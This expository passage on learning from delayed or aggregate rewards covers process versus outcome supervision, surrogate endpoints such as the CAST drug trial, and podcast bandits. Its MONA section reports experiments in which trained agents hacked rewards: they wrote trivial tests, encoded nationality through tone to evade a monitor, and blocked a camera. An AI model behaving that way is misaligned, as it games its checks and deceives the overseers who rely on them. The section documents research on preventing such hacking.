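Fitting step rewards to the totals first, then treating the fitted rewards as real, is simpler but can keep an agent from ever finding the best strategy. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an episode has two steps. The reward for the first step is the same whatever the agent does, and on the second step the agent chooses A or B. The agent considers two sets of rewards, one true and one false.

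| Rewards | First step | A on second step | B on second step | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

As long as the agent uses B, it gets 0.39, which is exactly consistent with both sets of rewards. If it settles on the false set, B looks better than A, so it keeps using B and never sees a total that contradicts its belief. It loses 0.01 per episode forever. An optimistic learning algorithm doesn't help if it takes the fitted rewards as given.

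The joint method finds that the true set fits the data just as well and predicts 0.40. It therefore tries A and gets 0.40, where the false set predicted 0.38. The loss in this example is tiny, but the same mechanism kept AIXI from trying a promising treatment.

### Two rewards that cancel

Coverability limits how many different situations an agent may have to explore. Many guarantees for agents that see the reward at every step instead assume that the rewards have a simple form. Chen and colleagues prove that such guarantees can fail completely when the agent sees only the total reward.

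In their example the agent knows how its actions change the state, and an episode has two steps. The agent first chooses a direction a from a finite list of directions in d-dimensional space. One direction on the list, v, is the right one, and the agent doesn't know which. Write m for the match between a and v, which is 1 if they are the same. The list is such that m is at most 2/3 for every wrong direction. The two rewards are

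- first step: (1 + m + max(0, m − 2/3))/3
- second step: (1 − m)/3

Both are generalized linear, meaning that each is a fixed function of a weighted sum of d numbers. Each also shows the agent how close its guess was. When the two are added, m cancels, which leaves

2/3 + max(0, m − 2/3)/3

The total therefore averages 0.667 for every wrong direction, however close it is to the right one, and 0.778 for the right direction. An agent that sees only the total has to try the directions on the list one by one. The list can hold at least 1.5^(d/2) directions, which is about 640 million for d = 100 and 4 × 10¹⁷ for d = 200.

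An agent that sees the second reward separately can learn from near misses. It needs on the order of d²/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ε = 0.1, that is 1 million episodes for d = 100 and 4 million for d = 200.

This doesn't contradict the earlier bound, because C here equals the number of directions on the list. The result is also a worst case that depends on exact cancellation. If a tenth of the slope remained in the total, an agent could follow it with about a hundred times as many episodes, which is far fewer than an exponential search would take. No theorem here determines how often rewards in real tasks cancel this closely.

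### When stored totals are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) seems to conflict with this. It shows that learning from stored totals is no harder than learning from stored step rewards, up to powers of H. Its method, the same one that failed above, fits step rewards to half of the totals, uses the fitted rewards to fill in the missing ones in the other half, and gives the result to an ordinary learning algorithm.

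For n trajectories and a finite set of candidate reward functions, the error in a strategy's estimated value is at most of order

H^(3/2) × √(C′ · ln(number of candidates/δ) / n)

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. C′ is the largest ratio between how often the strategy takes an action in a state and how often the data contain that action in that state. Suppose a neighbour tossed a coin every morning to choose A or B, in many twenty-day seasons, and the only state is the date. A strategy of using B every day does so on any given morning twice as often as the neighbour did, so C′ is 2. Only about one of his seasons in a million followed that strategy throughout. A cruder analysis, which compares whole trajectories, would replace the 2 with 1,048,576.

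The fitted rewards may be 0.2 too high on one step and 0.2 too low on another, and still match every total. Jia and colleagues prove that such errors do limited harm to a strategy that the data cover. Once the state in the middle of an episode is known, what happened before it doesn't affect what follows. If the errors before that state added up to widely different amounts in different episodes, later errors would often fail to cancel them, and the fitted totals would be wrong. The errors on each side of a state that the data visit often must therefore add up to nearly the same amount in every episode, so they still cancel when a new strategy passes through the same states.

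Good coverage assumes that someone has already done the searching. In the example with the hidden direction, C′ can be small only if a fair share of the stored episodes used the right direction. If the episodes are spread evenly over the list, C′ equals the length of the list, and the bound is again exponential in d. Coverage also explains why fitting rewards first works here. In the example with A and B, a dataset that contained both would include totals of 0.40 for A, which would rule out the false rewards.

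Sometimes the agent learns only which of two whole trajectories somebody preferred, not the total reward of either. All three groups extend their results to this case under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences. The dependence on the number of episodes stays the same, but the constants can be enormous. Jia and colleagues' bound contains the factor e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 7 for V = 1 and 500 million for V = 10.

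If the agent can restart from the middle of an episode, it can also turn outcomes into step rewards. It tries an action, continues with some fixed strategy, and sees how the episode ends. Jia and colleagues prove that the best strategy is preserved when the step reward is the action's advantage, which is how much better the action does than the fixed strategy's usual choice. Using the whole expected future reward instead may not preserve the best strategy, because it counts a late reward at every step up to the one where it arrives. Suppose one path earns 1 on its third and last step, and another earns 1.5 on its first step and nothing after. Adding up the expected future rewards gives 3 for the first path and 1.5 for the second, so the learner would choose the worse path.

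### Steps and answers in language models

Researchers who train language models on mathematics or programming have to choose between outcome supervision, which scores the final answer or the whole response, and process supervision, which scores each step.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) made an early comparison of feedback on each step with feedback on whole solutions, using mathematics problems. The experimenters sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and used them to train three kinds of reward model, which score solutions. The first learned from a larger reward model's labels on every step, the second from that larger model's verdicts on whole solutions, and the third from checks of the final answer. Each was then used to pick the best of 500 solutions. The reward model trained on step labels performed best at every amount of training data.

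Judging whole solutions also worked noticeably better than checking only the final answer, because wrong reasoning can end in a correct answer. Part of process supervision's advantage over answer checking therefore came from more accurate labels, not more detailed ones. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the gain from process supervision at about 8 percent, roughly equivalent to an eightfold increase in training compute. These reward models chose among finished solutions, so the comparison measured how well they judged, not how well a model would learn from their scores by trial and error.

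Responses have since become much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* cites an average of about 23,000 tokens for the model DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME competition. In one software-engineering setup, agents took about 64 turns and used 131,000 tokens per task. GRPO spreads the final reward evenly, so if the task fails, dozens of correct actions get the same penalty as a wrong tool call on turn 3 that came before them. The survey describes this even spreading as crude but workable for shorter responses.

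By the end of July 2026, the survey had found 56 methods that assign credit in new ways, 31 of them wholly or partly for agents that act over many turns. It doesn't rank them, because their experiments differ too much to compare. The evidence is also tentative. RREDCoT, for example, had mixed results against GRPO.

The coverage result of Jia and colleagues helps little at the token level. A language model's state is all the text so far, so the last state contains the whole trajectory. Covering each state therefore requires covering each complete response, and the difference between 2 and 1,048,576 disappears.

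Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out what this means for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. Each prompt has one correct response of N tokens, and each token has k possible values. The outcome reward is 1 if the whole response is correct and 0 otherwise. They use a form of REINFORCE without a baseline, so the model changes only after a correct response.

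Everything then depends on α, the probability that the base model (the model before this training) gives the correct response. For prompts where this probability is at least α, the number of responses to be scored is of order

(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

up to logarithms, where ε is the remaining error and γ measures how clearly the model's features separate correct tokens from wrong ones. If α is 1 percent, the first term is only 100. A model that guesses at random has α = k^(−N), and the first term becomes k^N.

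With process rewards, the model learns after each token whether the response is still correct. Even in the worst case, it needs only on the order of (Nk + 1/ε)/γ² checks. For N = 20 and k = 2, k^N is 1,048,576 and Nk is 40, the same numbers as for the combination lock.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also ask how far outcome rewards can reduce the error over all prompts. A base model trained on n correct examples already has an error of about 1/(γ²n). Using outcome rewards to reduce the error well below that can take on the order of k^N scored responses, because the remaining errors come from prompts that the base model has almost no chance of answering correctly. They prove that, in the worst case, no other way of training the base model on the same examples avoids this.

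An experiment tested the idea on artificial data with N = 128 and k = 32, where k^N is about 5 × 10¹⁹² and Nk is 4,096. The prompts clustered around 32 typical cases. For four of these, the base model's chance of a correct response was below one in a trillion. Training ran for 4,000 rounds of 1,024 responses each. With outcome rewards, none of the four improved and the overall error levelled off. With process rewards, the average chance of success on the four rose and the overall error kept falling. If the chance of success on such a prompt stayed at its initial level, the probability of getting even one correct response to it in a run's 4.1 million responses would be less than 1 in 200,000.

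The experiment used a small linear model and perfectly accurate process rewards, so it illustrates the theorem but doesn't measure how large language models behave. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite some researchers who find that outcome rewards give these models new abilities, and others who find that the rewards mostly make the models more likely to produce answers they could already give.

The barrier would remain even with a good model of the reward. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu point out that a learner might fit such a model from a moderate number of trajectories, as Jia and colleagues show, but still have to score exponentially many responses before finding a correct one.

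### Attempts that start afresh

All of these learners get fresh attempts. Chen and colleagues' agent starts each episode from a new draw from the same distribution, a language model can answer the same prompt thousands of times, and the stored datasets contain n independent trajectories. An agent that is never reset has only one trajectory, which lasts its whole lifetime. For n = 1, Ren and Xie's bound on the shortfall is of order H², which is uninformative because no agent can lose more than H.

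Having only one record also makes it harder to tell what an action contributed. *From Reasoning to Agentic* proves that one can measure this contribution without bias by restoring the exact situation before the action, trying an alternative, and comparing the average results. Without restoring the situation or adding assumptions, it may be impossible to tell even whether an action helped or hurt.

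For example, suppose the grower, without knowing it, uses B on humid days and A on dry days, and every harvest is good. B might be better on average because A would have failed on humid days, or A might be better because B would have failed on dry days. Her records would be the same in both cases, however long she kept them. Choosing by coin toss each morning would break the link with humidity, but she would then sometimes use the treatment that fails.

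An agent can create its own resets if its environment recovers. After each attempt on the slow soil, the grower could use A for twenty days until B's residues were gone. Each attempt would then take forty days instead of twenty, but would start from the same soil. If her choices changed the field permanently, she would have only one attempt at the combination. A light each morning would come too late to correct that morning's choice, so her chance of getting all twenty right would be one in 1,048,576 with or without it.

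## Whether early signals track the late objective

The light on the combination lock was always right, but few early signals are that reliable. The results for the surrogate index and for MetaBIO assume surrogacy, meaning that an action affects the late outcome only through the signal. Some field tests have checked this assumption against the late outcome once it was observed.

### Six quarters instead of nine years

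In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) tested their method on GAIN, a program that helped welfare recipients in California find work in the 1980s. They already had its late results. A randomized trial in Riverside offered the program to 4,405 people and withheld it from 1,040, and researchers tracked both groups for 36 quarters (nine years). The program raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that time.

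Athey and colleagues then tried to recover this figure using only each person's employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters. They fitted a linear regression that predicted the late outcome from these early signals, using 13,725 people from three other sites (Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego) and ignoring who there had been in the program. The regression's prediction for each person is the surrogate index, and they estimated the effect as the difference between its averages in Riverside's two groups.

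All figures below are in percentage points, and the true effect is 6.4.

| Quarters used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index | Effect the signals miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | −0.4 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | −0.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect. Assuming that the effect over those quarters would last gave a prediction of 11.7 points, which was too high because the program's effect later faded. The results for earnings were similar. The true gain was $249 a quarter, the index estimate was $239, and the effect over the first six quarters was $327.

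Part of this success is automatic, since the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which contribute about 2 of the 6.4 points. For the other thirty quarters, the true average effect is about 5.3 points and the index's prediction is about 5.0, so the method also did well on the quarters it had to predict.

With one quarter of data, the index failed, but the failure didn't show in the standard error, which was 0.3 points on an estimate of 1.1. The program's effect was still growing, from 4.9 points in the first quarter to about 12.5 in the second, so two people with the same first quarter had different prospects depending on whether they were in the program, which violates surrogacy. The last column measures the violation, but computing it takes the full nine years of data, so an evaluator in 1990 couldn't have known that six quarters would be enough and one wouldn't. Athey and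 colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched late results in past trials.

The other condition, comparability, failed their test. Even with six quarters of data, people in Riverside did about 1.1 points worse than people elsewhere with the same record, a gap too large to attribute to chance. A gap that is the same for every record cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's, which may be why the estimate was still accurate. The estimate's precision comes largely from the assumptions. Without assuming surrogacy, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points. Without assuming comparability, the range is −7.6 to 19.4.

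### Two months of listening

GAIN needed one estimate, whereas a recommender has to keep choosing while it learns. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) studied how Spotify could find out which new podcasts people keep returning to. The reward for a successful recommendation is the number of days, out of the next 59, on which the listener plays the show. A learner that waits for this number makes recommendations for two months before it gets its first result.

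Their method starts from 200 older shows, which give the usual pattern of listening and how strongly each day's listening goes with every other day's. For a new show it begins with the usual pattern, then corrects the forecast for all 59 days whenever another day of data comes in. With a single early signal, such as the average number of days played in the first week, the corrected forecast is

usual total + c/(v + w/n) × (early average − usual early average)

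Here v is the variance of the early average between shows, c is its covariance with the total, w is the variance between listeners to the same show, and n is the number of listeners. Suppose the standard deviation between shows is 0.3 days for the early average and 1.5 days for the total, their correlation is 0.7, and w is 2. If a show starts 0.3 days above the usual early average, its forecast is 0.86 days above the usual total when 100 people have tried it, and 1.05 days above when 10,000 have. The forecast error has a standard deviation of at least about 1.07 days however many people try the show in its first week, and only observing more days can lower that limit.

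The method tracks this uncertainty and uses it to explore. For each recommendation, it samples a plausible total for every show from the current forecasts and picks the show with the highest sampled total. This is Thompson sampling, the bandit form of the posterior sampling in Kosoy's work.

McDonald and colleagues tested the new method on listening records from 200 other shows over 180 simulated days. They compared it with a learner that waited for the full reward, one that used only whether people came back on the second day, and an unrealistic one that received all 59 days of data immediately. The learner that waited did poorly. The second-day learner kept up for about a month, then settled on a few shows that weren't the best, and its regret per step stopped falling. The new method came closest to the learner with immediate data. Eight days of listening by a large audience explained half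 of the variation between shows in the late reward, and a month explained 95 percent.

In another test, a new show replaced one of the 60 in the library each day. At that rate, about 36 percent of shows last sixty days, so most are gone before the first complete result arrives. The new method again did considerably better than waiting for complete results or relying on the second day.

Spotify now uses the idea in its live recommender. In a successor paper also titled *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) report that a randomized comparison on the live service showed a significant benefit. They also prove a regret bound that is tighter when the early days carry more information about the late reward. If the early days carry none, the bound reduces to the standard one for Thompson sampling with delayed rewards. Unlike the surrogate index, their method doesn't assume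 that the signals capture the whole effect, but it does assume that new shows resemble old ones. It also treats listening over two months as the goal, although Spotify adopted that measure as a stand-in for lasting satisfaction.

In both GAIN and the podcast tests, the early signals are part of the late outcome. Six quarters of work are part of nine years of work, and each day of listening adds one to the total. These cases are therefore weaker evidence for signals of a different kind from the objective. Even a signal that is part of the outcome can mislead if the harm comes later. For example, the grower's treatment C yields an extra kilo on each of the first twenty days, so an index built from treatments without delayed damage would rate it above A.

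### Fewer irregular beats and more deaths

After a heart attack, the damaged heart often produces extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts why doctors wanted to suppress them. An extra beat comes before the heart has filled, so the heart pumps too little blood, and a run of such beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, which is often fatal. Doctors could see on a recording within days that several drugs reduced the extra beats, but it took much more time to find out whether patients lived longer.

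The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also reduce deaths after a heart attack. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, it enrolled 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. The investigators gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo, and stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and 3.6 times as likely to die from a disturbed heart rhythm.

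In CAST, extra heartbeats failed as a surrogate for death. Suppose older records show that 10 percent of patients with frequent extra beats die within a given time, against 5 percent of those with few. If a drug moves every patient from the first group to the second, an index based on extra beats predicts that deaths will fall by half. If the drug instead multiplied deaths by the ratio found in CAST, 25 percent of the treated patients would die. Extra beats could still be a valid surrogate only if having fewer of them were itself deadly. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* gives a more plausible explanation, that the drugs suppressed the extra beats and also caused fatal rhythms. More patients or more precise recordings of extra beats wouldn't have revealed this second effect.

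An early signal other than extra heartbeats might have tracked the late objective. Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in patients with heart disease, and regulators approved it in 1985 for a serious rhythm disorder. An index based only on extra beats leaves out these safety data.

A small trial of a related drug, lorcainide, shows another way the signal can mislead. According to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, 48 patients took the drug and 47 took a placebo for six weeks. At the end, 2 of 24 patients on the drug had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators concluded that the drug was effective against such disturbances. But 9 patients on the drug had died, compared with 1 on placebo, and the six-week recordings came only from patients who were still alive and in the study. If a drug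 kills the patients with the worst rhythms, the average recording among the survivors improves.

*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* points out that few CAST patients had received procedures to restore blood flow to the heart, and that guidelines later extended the warning to kinds of heart disease the trial hadn't studied. It attributes the extra deaths to scar tissue and poor blood supply. CAST is still good evidence against assuming surrogacy, but it can't show how harmful the drug is to other groups of patients.

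### An overseer's forecast as the reward

An agent can also get its early signal from a person or a model that judges each action when the agent takes it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed a training method around such judgements at Google DeepMind. Their concern is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action a in state s that maximizes

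r(s, a) + expected later rewards

so an early action can pay off by corrupting how somebody scores the later ones. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) instead maximizes

r(s, a) + F(s, a)

where F is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes it without seeing what the action leads to. Later rewards don't enter the sum, so the agent gains nothing by setting them up, and any reward for planning ahead has to come through F.

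Unlike reward shaping, MONA leaves the late reward out of the sum on purpose, so nothing later cancels an error in the forecast.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then code that had to pass them. An automated judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. It scored higher than the MONA model on its own tests and lower on hidden ones of better quality. Both models had received the same rewards, and the only difference was that ordinary training also credited the tests with the later score of the code. (The experimenters had first told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, which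 makes the setting less natural.)

In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training never mentioned it, yet scored higher than is possible without using it. It described the same finances in a more doubtful tone for some nationalities, then used the tone to decide. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model reached about the best score possible without nationality, and the swap did not affect its score.

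The monitor's role is less clear because of a separate run in which the experimenters accidentally gave its score the wrong sign. The score then rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still omitted them. The experimenters suspect that the model tended not to mention nationality from the start.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw this happen, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second block and collect the reward again. The agent did the intended task when it optimized only one step ahead, as in MONA, but blocked the camera when its horizon was long enough. When the experimenters added noise to the overseer's forecasts, the one-step agent became less reliable, but some intermediate horizon still gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

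### When the overseer can't foresee the consequences

MONA's drawback is that the agent won't learn a good plan the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder and later admired. An overseer who shared the experts' first opinion would have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition, and they don't recommend it for current systems. They think accepting less reward may become worthwhile for much more capable systems, whose plans nobody can check.

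If F estimates what the best strategy would earn after each action, and is off by at most e, then the action that looks best is worse than the true best by at most 2e, so regret over T steps is at most 2eT. This bound grows in proportion to T unless the forecasts improve. On the slow soil, an overseer who doesn't know about B's residue gives both treatments the same forecast. The agent picks A for its extra kilo today and loses 2 kilos a day from then on, or 20,000 kilos over 10,000 days.

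Letting late results correct the forecasts can bring the hacking back. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion with an actual outcome. A fixed copy of the model read the rewritten application and made the decision, and they used the quality of that decision as the approval for the rewriting. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because the fixed copy responded to it.

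Some approaches fall between these extremes. An overseer who has learned about residues from other farms can put that knowledge into F without scoring this agent by its own results. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest hiring researchers or opening a prediction market, either of which could help predict effects that the overseer would miss. But traders in a market on loan decisions might notice the tone, predict a high score, and so raise approval for a trick that the overseer never spotted.

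MONA also doesn't address individual actions that look good but aren't. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer.

### Answers that agree with each other

If no overseer can judge an answer in time, a trainer might check whether the model's answers are consistent with one another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) includes this idea, consistency training, in its research agenda. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* gives the example of advice on designing experiments, which nobody can judge until the experiment is over. It cites a method by Wen and others (2025) that trains a model to give labels that predict one another well and contradict one another as little as possible. On the tasks they tried, the method nearly matched training on correct labels.

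Suppose the grower asks a model to compare five treatments two at a time, which makes ten questions. There are 1,024 ways to answer them, but only 120 correspond to a ranking. The rest contain a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Requiring consistency therefore removes 88 percent of the possibilities before the first harvest. The exact reverse of the true ranking always remains, because it is also consistent. Ruling it out requires outside information, either from a few late results or from what the model learned in earlier training.

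AISI warns that some consistency methods could themselves lead to misalignment. It asks whether the training can correct a model that starts out with harmful aims, and notes that earlier consistency methods often gave reward models no useful signal. It is also unclear which answers to compare. When a model ranks treatments, checking every group of three is enough to find any contradiction, but nobody knows whether checking groups of a fixed size is enough for questions in general, and the model may have to discover the relevant questions itself. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists consistency training among the oversight methods that still need empirical tests.

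### Rewards that stay observable in use

Many systems keep receiving a reward signal after release. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that such systems should keep learning from it. They use the term "measurable deployment" for situations where an agent can never be optimal, because it is too limited or its world is too large, but a signal still measures how well it is doing. Most developers nevertheless train a system, freeze it, and retrain it when its performance drops.

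Their two main examples produced measurable gains. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and uses the responses to update its model about every two hours. With this training, it made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both figures come from the same comparison, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01) and dismissed fewer. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began using the results of earlier matches to update how it matches drivers to riders. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches possible later. Behdin and colleagues cite gains of millions of rides and more than $30 million in revenue a year.

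Lyft's signal is close to what the company wants, since a completed ride is a large part of the service and is over within the hour. Cursor's is further away, because its training counts only each suggestion's own reward, as MONA would without a forecast. A suggestion that somebody accepts and later spends a week debugging therefore counts as a success. Behdin and colleagues also name click-through rates among the reliable signals that companies neglect. But McDonald and colleagues treat clicks as a typical short-term proxy, and in their test even a return on the second day stopped being a good guide after a month. These few examples can't show how often an observable reward is the true objective, but they show that the two can differ.

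Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to available, reliable signals. They concede that feedback on a robot vacuum is plentiful in the factory but sporadic in a home, and that a worn sensor can corrupt whatever the agent learns from it. When reward comes too late for useful credit assignment, they suggest learning from differences in value between the situations the agent encounters, which requires a good value function.

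In their case for continual learning, a recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what its users like, so a click may no longer predict satisfaction as it did when the system was new. Esposito and colleagues' guarantee for early signals doesn't cover a link between clicks and satisfaction that changes in this way.
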